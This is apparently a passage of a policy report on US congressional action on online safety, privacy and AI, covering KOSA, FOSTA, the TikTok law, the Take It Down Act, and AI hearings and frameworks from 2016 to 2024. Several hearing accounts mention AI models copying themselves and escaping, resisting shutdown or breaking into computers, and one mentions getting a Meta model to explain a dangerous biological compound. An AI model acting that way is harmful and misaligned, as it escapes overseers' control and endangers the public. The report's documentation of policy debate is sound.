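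The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 was a compromise. It would have limited the data that companies could collect and overridden most state privacy laws, with listed exceptions. Individuals could have sued, but only from two years after the law took effect. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill by 53 to 2 in July 2022, with two California Democrats opposed, but it never reached the House floor. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, said that it did not guarantee the same protections as her state's law. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, considered its enforcement too weak, so the bill might have stalled in the Senate even if the House had passed it.

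In April 2024 Cantwell agreed on a new draft, the American Privacy Rights Act, with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Washington Republican who then chaired the House committee. It gave individuals a stronger right to sue in return for overriding most state laws. This bill did not get as far as the first one. House Republican leaders opposed it, partly because of the lawsuits, and civil rights groups turned against it after its drafters removed protections against algorithmic discrimination. McMorris Rodgers canceled the markup on June 27, minutes before it was due to start.

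Meanwhile, four more states passed general consumer privacy laws in 2026, bringing the total to 24, according to the National Law Review's *Making Sense of the Major Changes for Minors Online* (2026). Each new law gives companies another reason to want a single federal standard. But it also gives another state's members of Congress a law to defend against preemption, so the bargain gets harder to reach the longer Congress waits.

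### The Kids Online Safety Act

KOSA's central provision is a duty of care. The Senate's 2026 version would require platforms to use reasonable care, when designing features, to prevent or reduce certain harms to minors. Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* lists these harms: sexual exploitation, suicidal behavior, eating and substance use disorders, compulsive use, and some anxiety and depressive disorders linked to compulsive use. The duty applies to the design of features, such as autoplaying videos, because a rule about particular posts would be more likely to violate the First Amendment.

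The Senate passed an earlier version by 91 to 3 on July 30, 2024. A House committee approved its own revision that September, but Speaker Mike Johnson and other Republican leaders worried about its effect on speech and never held a floor vote. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

House Republicans returned to the subject in late 2025 with a version without a duty of care. It became part of the KIDS Act package, which the Energy and Commerce Committee approved on a party-line vote in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kids Online Safety Bills Hit Hurdles in Congress* (2026). Committee chair Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, then negotiated a compromise with Pallone. Broadband Breakfast's *House Leaders Reach Deal on Kids Online Safety Package* (2026) reports that it doubled the length of the bill, added privacy protections for teenagers and narrowed the preemption of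 state laws. The House passed the bill on June 29 by 267 to 117 under suspension of the rules, 11 votes more than the required two-thirds. Democrats split 104 to 85.

The House bill would require platforms to adopt and enforce "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" to deal with the listed harms. A company with a good compliance program could plausibly meet that standard even if one of its features kept hurting children. KOSA's Senate sponsors rejected it for this reason. Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026), in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act*, called it "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability."

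The Senate Commerce Committee approved the version with the duty of care by voice vote on August 5. On September 30 Blumenthal asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, arguing that platforms would restrict lawful speech to avoid liability. Thune, now the majority leader, could still have scheduled an ordinary vote. Given the result in 2024, the bill would very likely have had the 60 votes needed to end debate.

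In early November, 45 state and territorial attorneys general urged Congress to pass the Senate version, which would let states keep stronger rules, according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*. Unless the two chambers agree on a text in the lame duck session, the bill will lapse again on January 3. The chambers also have not agreed on a related bill to update the 1998 children's privacy law. The Senate passed its version, which would extend the law to teenagers up to 16, by unanimous consent in March 2026, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. The House put its own version into the KIDS Act.

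### FOSTA and its effects

FOSTA, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, passed the House by 388 to 25 and the Senate by 97 to 2. Rand Paul and Ron Wyden, a co-author of Section 230, cast the two Senate votes against it. The act made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate someone else's prostitution. It also removed Section 230 as a defense in certain state prosecutions and in some civil suits by trafficking victims.

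The law almost immediately changed what websites allowed. Craigslist closed its personal ads within days of the Senate vote, saying it could not risk liability for what users posted there. The FBI seized Backpage, the site that had prompted the law, five days before Trump signed the bill, and prosecutors charged its owners under older statutes.

Prosecutors made little use of their new power. In a 2021 review that FOSTA required, the Government Accountability Office found that the Justice Department had brought one case under the new crime in about three years. Officials said that older charges, such as racketeering and money laundering, had worked well. The office also found that sites had moved abroad and that gathering evidence had become harder. The act also helped victims in court less than its supporters had hoped. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that victims could sue a website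 under FOSTA's exception only if the site itself had knowingly taken part in trafficking, not if it had just failed to remove the traffickers' posts.

Sex workers reported serious harm after FOSTA passed and the government seized Backpage. For their 2020 study *Erased*, Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf surveyed about 100 people who sold sex online. Nearly three-quarters said their finances had become less stable, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The respondents were volunteers recruited by activist networks, so the survey cannot show how common these experiences were. It also cannot separate the effect of the law from that of the seizure. Still, the evidence of benefits is thin, and nobody has shown that FOSTA reduced trafficking.

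### The TikTok law

Congress acted much faster against TikTok, a video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Many members saw ByteDance as a national security threat because they feared that China's government could use the app to collect Americans' data or influence what Americans saw. On March 5, 2024, members introduced a bill to force a sale. Two days later the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 50 to 0 after a classified briefing, and on March 13 the House passed it 352 to 65. TikTok urged its users to call Congress, and the flood of calls seems only to have strengthened members' worries about the app's influence.

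The Senate was moving more slowly, so House leaders attached a revised version to a package of aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. President Joe Biden signed it on April 24. The law required app stores and hosting companies to drop TikTok unless ByteDance sold it by January 19, 2025. The president could grant one extension of up to 90 days if a sale was well under way. The same package barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China and other adversaries, but American companies could mostly go on buying it.

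The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the TikTok law two days before the deadline. On January 20, his first day back in office, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it. He had tried to ban the app in his first term but later came to like it. Over the following year he extended the reprieve several times, although the statute did not permit these extensions. Congress did not stop him.

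The sale closed in January 2026. American and allied investors took control of TikTok's US business, while ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the law's limit of 20 percent. Mike Masnick (2026) argues on the blog Techdirt that the outcome shows the original fears were empty, since Americans still use the same app. Another reading is that the fears were real but the president and Congress stopped acting on them once the politics changed. In either case, the law's large majorities in Congress did not ensure that the government would carry it out.

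### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act of 2025 bears more directly on AI than the other laws in this group. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who sponsored it with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, calls it the only law Congress has enacted restricting AI. That is fair for private use, but defense bills have also limited how the government uses AI.

Cruz took up the issue after a Texas teenager, Elliston Berry, told his office that when she was 14, a classmate had used AI to turn ordinary photographs of her into fake nudes. Her family had spent months asking Snapchat to remove the images, and according to Cruz, the company removed them within hours of a call from his office.

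The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if a minor. Platforms must also remove such an image, and try to find copies, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. The FTC enforces this removal rule, which took effect in May 2026. Kenneth Zeran, who could not make America Online take down the posts about him in 1995, had wanted a similar rule for libel, but this one covers only intimate images published without consent.

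Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok supported the bill, and First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for it, but it took two attempts to pass. The Senate passed it in December 2024, and congressional leaders included it in a year-end spending bill. They dropped the measure when they cut down the spending bill, which Trump and Elon Musk had attacked as too large. In 2025 the Senate passed the measure by unanimous consent, and the House passed it 409 to 2.

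Civil liberties groups supported the criminal penalties but objected to the removal rule. The Take It Down Act has no process for users to contest a removal and no penalty for knowingly filing a false notice, both of which exist in the copyright law on which the rule is loosely based. A small site with 48 hours to decide may delete whatever people complain about, as the judge in Zeran's case had predicted. Critics could also cite Trump, who told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. The removal rule is too recent for good research on how often people abuse it.

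In January 2026 the Senate passed a companion bill, the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or share them. The bill also had to pass the House, but Mollenkamp found in mid-November that the House had not taken it up.

### Chatbots and children

Lawmakers took up AI chatbots much sooner than they took up social media. In September 2025, parents of two teenagers who had died by suicide told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee about their children's long conversations with chatbots. By September 2026, people had filed at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over alleged harms from chatbots, many involving children, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters, settled several of these lawsuits in January 2026.

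The strictest federal proposal is probably the GUARD Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to verify users' ages. The House's KIDS Act has milder rules for chatbots, which would have to disclose that they are AI, give out crisis hotline information when a user discusses suicide, and suggest a break after three hours of continuous use. Companies would also need policies against promoting drugs, gambling or sexual exploitation to minors.

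On August 5, along with KOSA, the Senate Commerce Committee approved three more AI bills by voice vote: the CHATBOT Act, from Cruz, Schatz and John Curtis, a Utah Republican; the Youth AI Privacy Act, from Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat; and a bill on AI toys. The committee announced the votes in *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. The children's advocacy group Fairplay, quoted in Common Dreams' *Senate Panel Advances Kids Online Safety Package Despite Civil Liberties Concerns*, says the first two bills would between them limit chatbots' long-term memory of minors, ban advertising to minors through chatbots and restrict the use of minors' data to train AI models.

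Senators had already introduced other chatbot bills that summer. Curtis and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a chatbot safety framework in June, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). In July, Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, proposed barring chatbots from having romantic conversations with children or encouraging self-harm, as News 12 reported in *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). As of early December 2026, none of these bills had become law. The number of bills shows broad concern, but it also means that the sponsors have to agree on which text to advance.

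Victims of chatbots may depend less on Congress than victims of social media did. Section 230 protects companies from liability only for information that someone else provides, and a chatbot composes its own replies. The courts have not settled whether the law covers generative AI, but the two lawmakers who wrote Section 230 have both said that it was not meant to. If judges agree, lawsuits could push AI companies to make safer products, a pressure that social media companies largely escaped.

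### Why Congress passed so little

Lobbying is the most popular explanation for why so few laws passed. Meta alone spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024. A 2022 antitrust bill would have stopped the largest platforms from favoring their own products. It cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee 16 to 6 but, after an expensive industry campaign, never got a floor vote. The laws that passed fit this explanation fairly well. Facebook backed FOSTA after sponsors revised it, and the big platforms backed the Take It Down Act. TikTok is the exception, since it spent heavily and lost, but its American rivals stood to gain from its removal. Companies can also shape a law instead of blocking it. NPR found that some state chatbot laws enacted in 2026, which industry had helped draft, exempt most of the popular chatbots.

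Lobbying is a weaker explanation for KOSA's failure. The bill won 91 votes in the Senate despite Meta's opposition, and Snap, X and Microsoft supported it. Its opponents also included groups with no commercial interest in defeating it, such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

The parties' disagreement over content moderation explains why Congress has not rewritten Section 230. Many Democrats have wanted platforms to remove more falsehoods and hate speech, while many Republicans have accused platforms of censoring conservatives. Ben Sasse, a Nebraska Republican, warned Zuckerberg in 2018 not to leave the hearing thinking Congress was united behind policing more speech. Both Biden and Trump called for an end to Section 230, for nearly opposite reasons. But a privacy bill doesn't require agreement about moderation, and the 2022 privacy bill left committee with almost unanimous support.

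The First Amendment makes it hard to regulate what children may see, and federal courts have blocked several state laws that do so. The bills that Congress passed mostly avoided this problem. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law because it concerned foreign control of the company, and the Take It Down Act covers a category of images with little claim to First Amendment protection. The First Amendment is a much weaker explanation for why Congress has not passed a privacy law, since two dozen states have passed their own.

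Those states also give reason to doubt that Congress passed few laws mainly because it lacked expertise, since their legislatures generally have fewer staff and face many of the same lobbyists. FOSTA suggests that lack of expertise affects the quality of laws more than their number. The House passed it despite a Justice Department letter that day warning that part of the bill would make trafficking cases harder to prosecute and that another part might be unconstitutional.

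Rivalry between committees and chambers is the explanation that best fits the failures. Cantwell and the House negotiators each preferred their own privacy bill in 2022, and the two chambers have now passed or approved incompatible versions of KOSA. For FOSTA, by contrast, House leaders combined the rival House and Senate texts. But rivalry partly reflects how much is at stake, because committee leaders give way more easily when the stakes are low.

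The laws that passed dealt with something almost no member would defend, such as child trafficking or fake nudes of teenagers, or with a company that belonged to a foreign rival. They did not override a body of state law and, except for the TikTok law, they left alone how the large platforms make money. The privacy bills had none of these advantages. The Senate's KOSA would let states keep stronger rules, but it targets features that keep users on the large platforms and so bring in advertising money. A law on the safety of frontier models would also lack most of these advantages.

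### The argument that inaction was better

Some critics are glad most of these bills failed. They can point to FOSTA, which passed almost unanimously, did little visible good and probably hurt people whom Congress had not consulted. KOSA could have gone wrong in a similar way. The ACLU opposes both chambers' versions on First Amendment grounds. Markey voted for the Senate version in committee but said he still feared officials could use it against LGBTQ young people. Platforms might also check everyone's identity to find out who is a minor, even though both bills say they do not require this.

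The same argument now applies to chatbots. Ambrose (2026) wrote *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology. Ambrose says many bills copy ineffective measures from social media, such as age verification and outright bans, and recommends better parental controls and narrower safeguards against documented harms.

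Waiting also had drawbacks. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay states up to about $17 billion and to restrict minors' use of Facebook and Instagram, though a court must still approve the settlement. If the states' claims were even partly right, children went without those protections for years while Congress debated them. The case for inaction is also much stronger for rules about content than for rules about data. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group that has criticized KOSA and the CHATBOT Act, told senators in August that the best way to protect children online was a comprehensive privacy law. Congress had abandoned attempts to pass one in 2022 and again in 2024.

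## 2016 to 2024: the first AI hearings, closed forums and reports

Congress held its first hearing devoted to AI on November 30, 2016. Ted Cruz, who then chaired the Senate Commerce subcommittee on space and science, invited five witnesses. According to *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, from his office, they came from Microsoft, NASA, Carnegie Mellon University, a Texas cancer center and OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory less than a year old.

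Cruz said many people believed that no technology would shape the next 50 years more than AI. He expected it to help doctors find diseases earlier and to speed up economic growth, and he thought Congress would have to consider its effects on work and privacy. He dwelt on the danger that China or Russia might take the lead from the United States. He mentioned "potential threats" in closing but said nothing about people losing control of AI.

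The White House had published an AI report with 23 policy recommendations seven weeks before the hearing, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) noted. The senators were more interested in removing barriers to the technology, according to *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016), a summary by CRA, an association of computing researchers. Congress had taken the same approach in its internet laws of the 1990s.

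OpenAI returned to Congress in June 2018 for a House Science hearing. The House record lists its co-founder Greg Brockman alongside the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office. OpenAI had published a charter two months earlier that made AGI its stated mission, so the company's ambition was public more than four years before most members had heard of it.

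### The research law of 2020

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 authorized roughly $6 billion for research over five years, most of it for the National Science Foundation, though Congress would have to provide the money in later spending bills. The act also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write a framework for managing AI risks, which the institute published in January 2023 for voluntary use by companies.

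Trump vetoed the defense bill that contained the act, partly because the bill did not repeal Section 230. His objections had nothing to do with AI. Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021, and the act became law.

### Altman's request for a license

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months voters were raising AI with their senators. On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor known for criticizing current AI systems.

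Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing remarks that ChatGPT had written, read in a voice that software had cloned from his floor speeches. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) described the senators' questioning as polite, in contrast to earlier hearings with social media executives.

Much of the hearing was about those earlier hearings. In *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush record of the session, Blumenthal says that Congress had the same choice with social media and "failed to seize that moment." He wanted AI companies to test their systems, disclose known risks, give independent researchers access and be liable for harm. Richard Durbin recalled that the government had been inclined to get out of the way of online platforms, and said he was unhappy with the result.

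The senators agreed that Congress had failed on social media but drew different lessons. Hawley and Lindsey Graham wanted victims to be able to sue. Marsha Blackburn wanted a national privacy law first. Altman disputed the comparison with social media, telling Amy Klobuchar that ChatGPT was a tool for making content, which social media or other channels would still have to spread.

Altman proposed a federal license for powerful AI and gave the details when John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific rules. A new agency would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could take the license away. Before release, a model would have to pass safety tests, including a test of whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Outside experts would audit companies' compliance.

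Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked how a law should define the systems that need a license. Altman said the easiest measure would be the computing power used to train a model, though Congress would have to adjust the threshold as algorithms improved. He preferred to define them by what they could do, and suggested licensing models that could manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Sponsors of later bills have used both methods.

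Altman told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that the license was meant for systems approaching AGI and that the models of 2023 did not need one. He also wanted to spare start-ups and researchers who share their models openly. He said the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies.

Graham liked the idea and compared it to the license needed to build a nuclear power plant. Montgomery disagreed, and said IBM wanted existing agencies to enforce rules for particular uses of AI, such as in elections. Marcus supported an agency but warned of regulatory capture, in which rules burden small companies so heavily that only the big ones can comply. Hawley thought agencies in Washington were usually captured and suggested a federal right to sue instead. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade.

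Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, told the witnesses that their companies would "run circles around" an agency without enough money and scientists, and no one at the hearing offered a solution.

Durbin said he could not recall a company pleading with senators to regulate it. Critics of Altman suspected that licensing would protect OpenAI from competitors. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before releasing AI models would be disastrous, which gives some support to doubts about how firmly he had favored licensing.

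### Questions about jobs and extinction

Blumenthal read Altman a sentence Altman had published in 2015, which called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, and called job loss his own "biggest nightmare." The sentence was about human survival, but Altman responded by talking about jobs. He said GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, was good at tasks rather than whole jobs, and would eliminate some jobs and create better ones.

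Marcus told Blumenthal that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world," and added that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong." He did not mention extinction, and no senator pressed him to be more specific.

Kennedy was blunter, asking the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that this might not stop them from regulating it, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use it to kill everyone. He was partly joking, and the remark is poor evidence that he expected this. Near the end, Hawley's list of the harms he had noted during the hearing included lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of people's behavior and opinions, and damage to elections, but not extinction.

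Hawley also asked about an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Marcus had signed it, but said his real concern was releasing untested systems to 100 million people. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, but he opposed a pause of fixed length. Blumenthal feared that adversaries would not pause. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said that nobody was pausing and that "this thing is a race."

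Two weeks later Altman signed a public statement that called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He had avoided saying this to the senators. The signers included top executives of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say*. One member of Congress also signed, Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a degree in computer science.

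### The July hearing

When the subcommittee met again on July 25, Blumenthal spoke about extinction himself. In the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he says that people in Connecticut and elsewhere kept using the word "scary," and that the image of an AI out of control held their attention. He had decided that the country needed a new agency to write rules and pay for research on countermeasures, for example against a system that resists being turned off. He still counted job losses among the worst dangers.

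Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, focused on biological weapons. Some steps in making them require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, he said, which helps protect the public. Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months testing whether AI could fill in those steps, and found that it could fill in some, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would be able to fill in all of them within two to three years. He asked Congress to secure the supply of AI chips, to require safety tests before release, and to fund research on testing, because no one yet knew how to find all of a model's dangerous abilities.

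Amodei was extrapolating from unpublished work, and his company had a commercial interest in being seen as more careful than its competitors. Later events partly support his forecast, though Anthropic's finding was weaker than what he had predicted. In May 2025 the company added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training who wanted such weapons.

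Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor whose research helped make modern AI possible, told the senators that he had once expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries but now thought it could arrive within a few years or decades. He estimated that good regulation could cut the chance of a "rogue AI" by a factor of about 100. He did not explain at the hearing how he got this figure, so it is best read as a sign of how much he thought regulation mattered. Because some people would break any rules, he also wanted several allied countries to run secure laboratories to develop defenses.

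Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had spent about a decade on what he called the problem of control, or how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves. He said developers do not know what goals their language models have absorbed from imitating human writing. He proposed that the government force companies to withdraw any system that breaks into other computers, copies itself or helps terrorists build biological weapons. A company could sell the system again only after showing that it would never repeat the behavior. Russell argued that no agency could match the industry's spending, which he put at around $10 billion a month, but that fear of a recall would make companies spend their own money on safety.

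Only five senators attended, on a day when many were flying back to Washington. Apart from Blumenthal, they asked mostly about other topics. Hawley questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, the pay of Kenyan workers who had screened violent text for OpenAI, and what would happen to chip supplies if China invaded Taiwan. His nightmare was an AI industry controlled by two or three corporations. Blackburn asked about songwriters. Klobuchar asked about fake campaign videos and phone scams, and warned that if Congress did not act soon, "we could decay into not just partisanship but inaction."

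### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley published their plan on September 8, 2023, as a short five-part outline called the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act.

The first was a license requirement, under which companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To get a license, they would need programs for managing risk, testing models before release, governing their data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants. Its staff would follow strict conflict-of-interest rules, to address Hawley's worry about regulatory capture.

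The second part covered legal liability. The oversight body and private citizens could sue companies whose systems violated privacy or civil rights or caused other recognized harms, and Congress would state that Section 230 does not protect AI. The third part, on national security, would use export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries.

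The fourth part, on transparency, would require developers to disclose essential facts about a model's training data, accuracy and safety. People would have a right to know that they were dealing with an AI, and the oversight body would keep a public database of incidents. The last part, on consumers and children, would require companies using AI for important decisions to install "safety brakes" and let people ask for a human review. It would also set strict limits on generative AI for children.

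The outline gave no threshold for "sophisticated" models and no test that a model had to pass, and it did not specify whether the oversight body would be a new agency. The subcommittee discussed the outline at a September 12 hearing that also covered elections, children's safety, jobs and competition, according to Tiber Creek Group's *Oversight of AI* (2023) and the hearing's witnesses. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, supported licensing. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators that uncontrollable AGI was science fiction. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, warned that transparency and similar steps would be half measures without firm limits on what companies could build.

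Blumenthal and Hawley never turned the whole outline into a bill, but they introduced a short bill to deny Section 230 protection to generative AI. In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, and Cruz objected. In 2025 the two senators introduced a bill on testing advanced models.

### Schumer's closed forums

Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who led the Senate majority, thought hearings were the wrong way to learn about AI. In a June 2023 speech, he argued that the technology would change before senators could act if they kept taking five-minute turns asking questions. He organized nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023 with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. More than 150 people took part.

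The first forum, on September 13, drew the most attention. Altman, Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and the heads of Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM met with union leaders, civil rights advocates and researchers. More than 60 senators attended at least part of it. Later forums were smaller and covered innovation, jobs, high-risk uses, elections, privacy and liability, copyright and transparency, extreme risks, and national security.

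Schumer closed the forums to reporters and the public so that participants would speak candidly and senators would not perform for cameras. Hearings such as Zuckerberg's in 2018 gave him some reason to do this. But at the first forum, senators mostly listened and had to submit their questions in writing, so they lost the chance to press the executives.

Hawley stayed away and complained that Schumer had invited the country's biggest monopolists to advise Congress in private. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that billionaires were lobbying senators behind closed doors without facing questions. Other critics thought executives had too many seats, although the later forums included many more academics and advocates.

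Although the forums were closed, Schumer's office published many of the written statements, and participants described the discussions to reporters. By several accounts, Schumer asked at the first forum whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. They disagreed, however, about what that role should be. According to an IBM colleague who later spoke to Roll Call, Montgomery told one forum that AI was not an existential risk and that the country did not need a licensing system.

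The Washington Post reported a sharper exchange. Tristan Harris, who runs a group critical of technology companies, said his staff had gotten a freely available Meta model to explain how to make a dangerous biological compound. Zuckerberg replied that people could find such instructions online. His reply did not address the danger Amodei had described in July, which concerned steps people could not find online.

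### The forum on "doomsday scenarios"

On December 6 Schumer held a forum titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios." "Alignment" means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. The worried participants included Bengio, Russell and Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has warned since the 2000s that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Bourgon asked for government oversight of the advanced chips used to train AI and for an international coalition to control the most dangerous work.

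Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation made the skeptics' case in *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios* (Omaar, 2023). She described three ways extremely capable AI might in theory cause a catastrophe. Its makers could build a system that behaves in ways they did not intend, a terrorist or hostile state could misuse one, or AI could upset the balance between nuclear powers, for example by finding an enemy's hidden missiles. But she argued that talk of "God-like AI" was a way of frightening people, and compared it to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

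The comparison has a weakness because physicists could check the collider's safety against well-tested theory and against cosmic rays, which have produced more violent collisions for billions of years. AI developers have no similar check, and Russell had told the senators in July that the internal workings of language models "remain a mystery." Omaar did not rely only on the comparison, and she accepted that policymakers could not know which experts were right and should prepare for the possibility of AGI.

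She proposed an institute modeled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would agree on a definition of AGI, design tests for it, and plan whom to alert if someone built it. AI companies would take part voluntarily. The institute would be a cheap way to settle some arguments about definitions, but it would be of little use if Bengio and Russell were right, because it would alert people only after AGI existed.

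Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, also attended as a skeptic. He wrote afterwards that he still worried about regulators stifling innovation and open-source AI in the name of safety, but was glad so many capable people in government were paying attention. Schumer heard both sides of the argument, but the forum had no way of deciding between them. Senators took no vote, and they did not publish findings until the following May.

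### Who paid the congressional fellows

Members relied heavily on staff for this subject, and outside groups paid some of those staff. In October 2023 Politico reported on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology experts in congressional offices, committees and federal agencies and pays their salaries. Horizon got much of its money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy had spent heavily on research into catastrophic risks from AI and had personal and financial links to OpenAI and Anthropic.

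Critics quoted by Politico feared that the fellows would turn Congress's attention to speculative disasters and away from present harms such as biased algorithms. They also thought that licensing, which some people in this network favored, would benefit the leading companies. Horizon replied that it chose fellows for their expertise, did not require them to hold any particular view, and gave its funders no say in who was selected or where they worked. Defenders of the program pointed out that Congress had used outside-funded fellows for decades because it employed few technical experts.

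In December Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had similarly helped pay for AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed in Senate offices. The association said that donors did not choose the fellows or their assignments.

The two stories established who paid whom but did not show that a fellow had changed a bill. Congress did not pass a licensing law or anything close to one, so the philanthropists' influence on legislation, if they had any, was small. They may have had more influence on which risks members heard about, but that would be much harder to measure.

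### The Romney framework

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas) and Angus King (I-Maine) proposed rules covering only extreme risks from AI. They warned that advanced AI could one day help people develop "biological, chemical, cyber, or nuclear weapons" (quoted in Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*).

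The framework covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was probably more than any model had used at the time. A model also had to be either general-purpose or meant for a dangerous field such as bioengineering. Under the framework, sellers of large amounts of computing power would report certain purchases and check who their customers were. Developers would notify the government, build in safeguards against the four dangers and protect their models from theft. Before releasing a model, a company would need a license based on an evaluation of those dangers.

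This proposal was more precise and much narrower than the Blumenthal-Hawley outline. It left out jobs, elections and privacy, which made it easier for Republicans to support. It also left out loss of control as a danger in its own right, even though Bengio and Russell had made that the center of their testimony. The senators did not choose among a new agency, an existing department and a coordinating body.

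Romney told Roll Call that a law was unlikely that year because "we move as slow as molasses." On December 19, 2024, the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced a bill based on the framework. It lapsed two weeks later, when the Congress ended and Romney retired.

### The Senate roadmap

On May 15, 2024, Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published the results of their forums as a "roadmap" for the Senate's committees. Their clearest request was at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside the military. On most other subjects, they asked the committees to consider legislation and left them to decide its content.

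Some members and outside experts complained that the roadmap played down the risk of catastrophe. Roll Call found that the document and the material published with it mentioned existential risk only once, in a remark that some participants in one forum were "quite concerned" about severe harm while others were more optimistic. Romney noted that no federal regulation yet restricted the kinds of AI development that could lead to such harm. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official at the Center for a New American Security, argued that if the government waited for concrete harm before regulating frontier models, it would almost certainly be too late.

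The roadmap did address the subject, though the complaint is fair about emphasis. In a passage that Wasil and Durgin reproduce, it called on committees to define AGI more clearly, to estimate its likelihood and the size of its risks, and to develop "an appropriate policy framework based on that analysis." It also encouraged work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. But it set no deadline, put no committee in charge and contained no rule for companies to follow. Civil society groups instead criticized it for including too little on discrimination, surveillance and corporate power.

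The Future of AI Innovation Act, a modest bill from Maria Cantwell and Young that fit the roadmap's approach, got further than the licensing plans. It would have given the government's new AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis and had it develop voluntary standards. It would also have had officials seek agreement with allied countries on common standards. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in July 2024, but it never reached a floor vote.

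### The House task force

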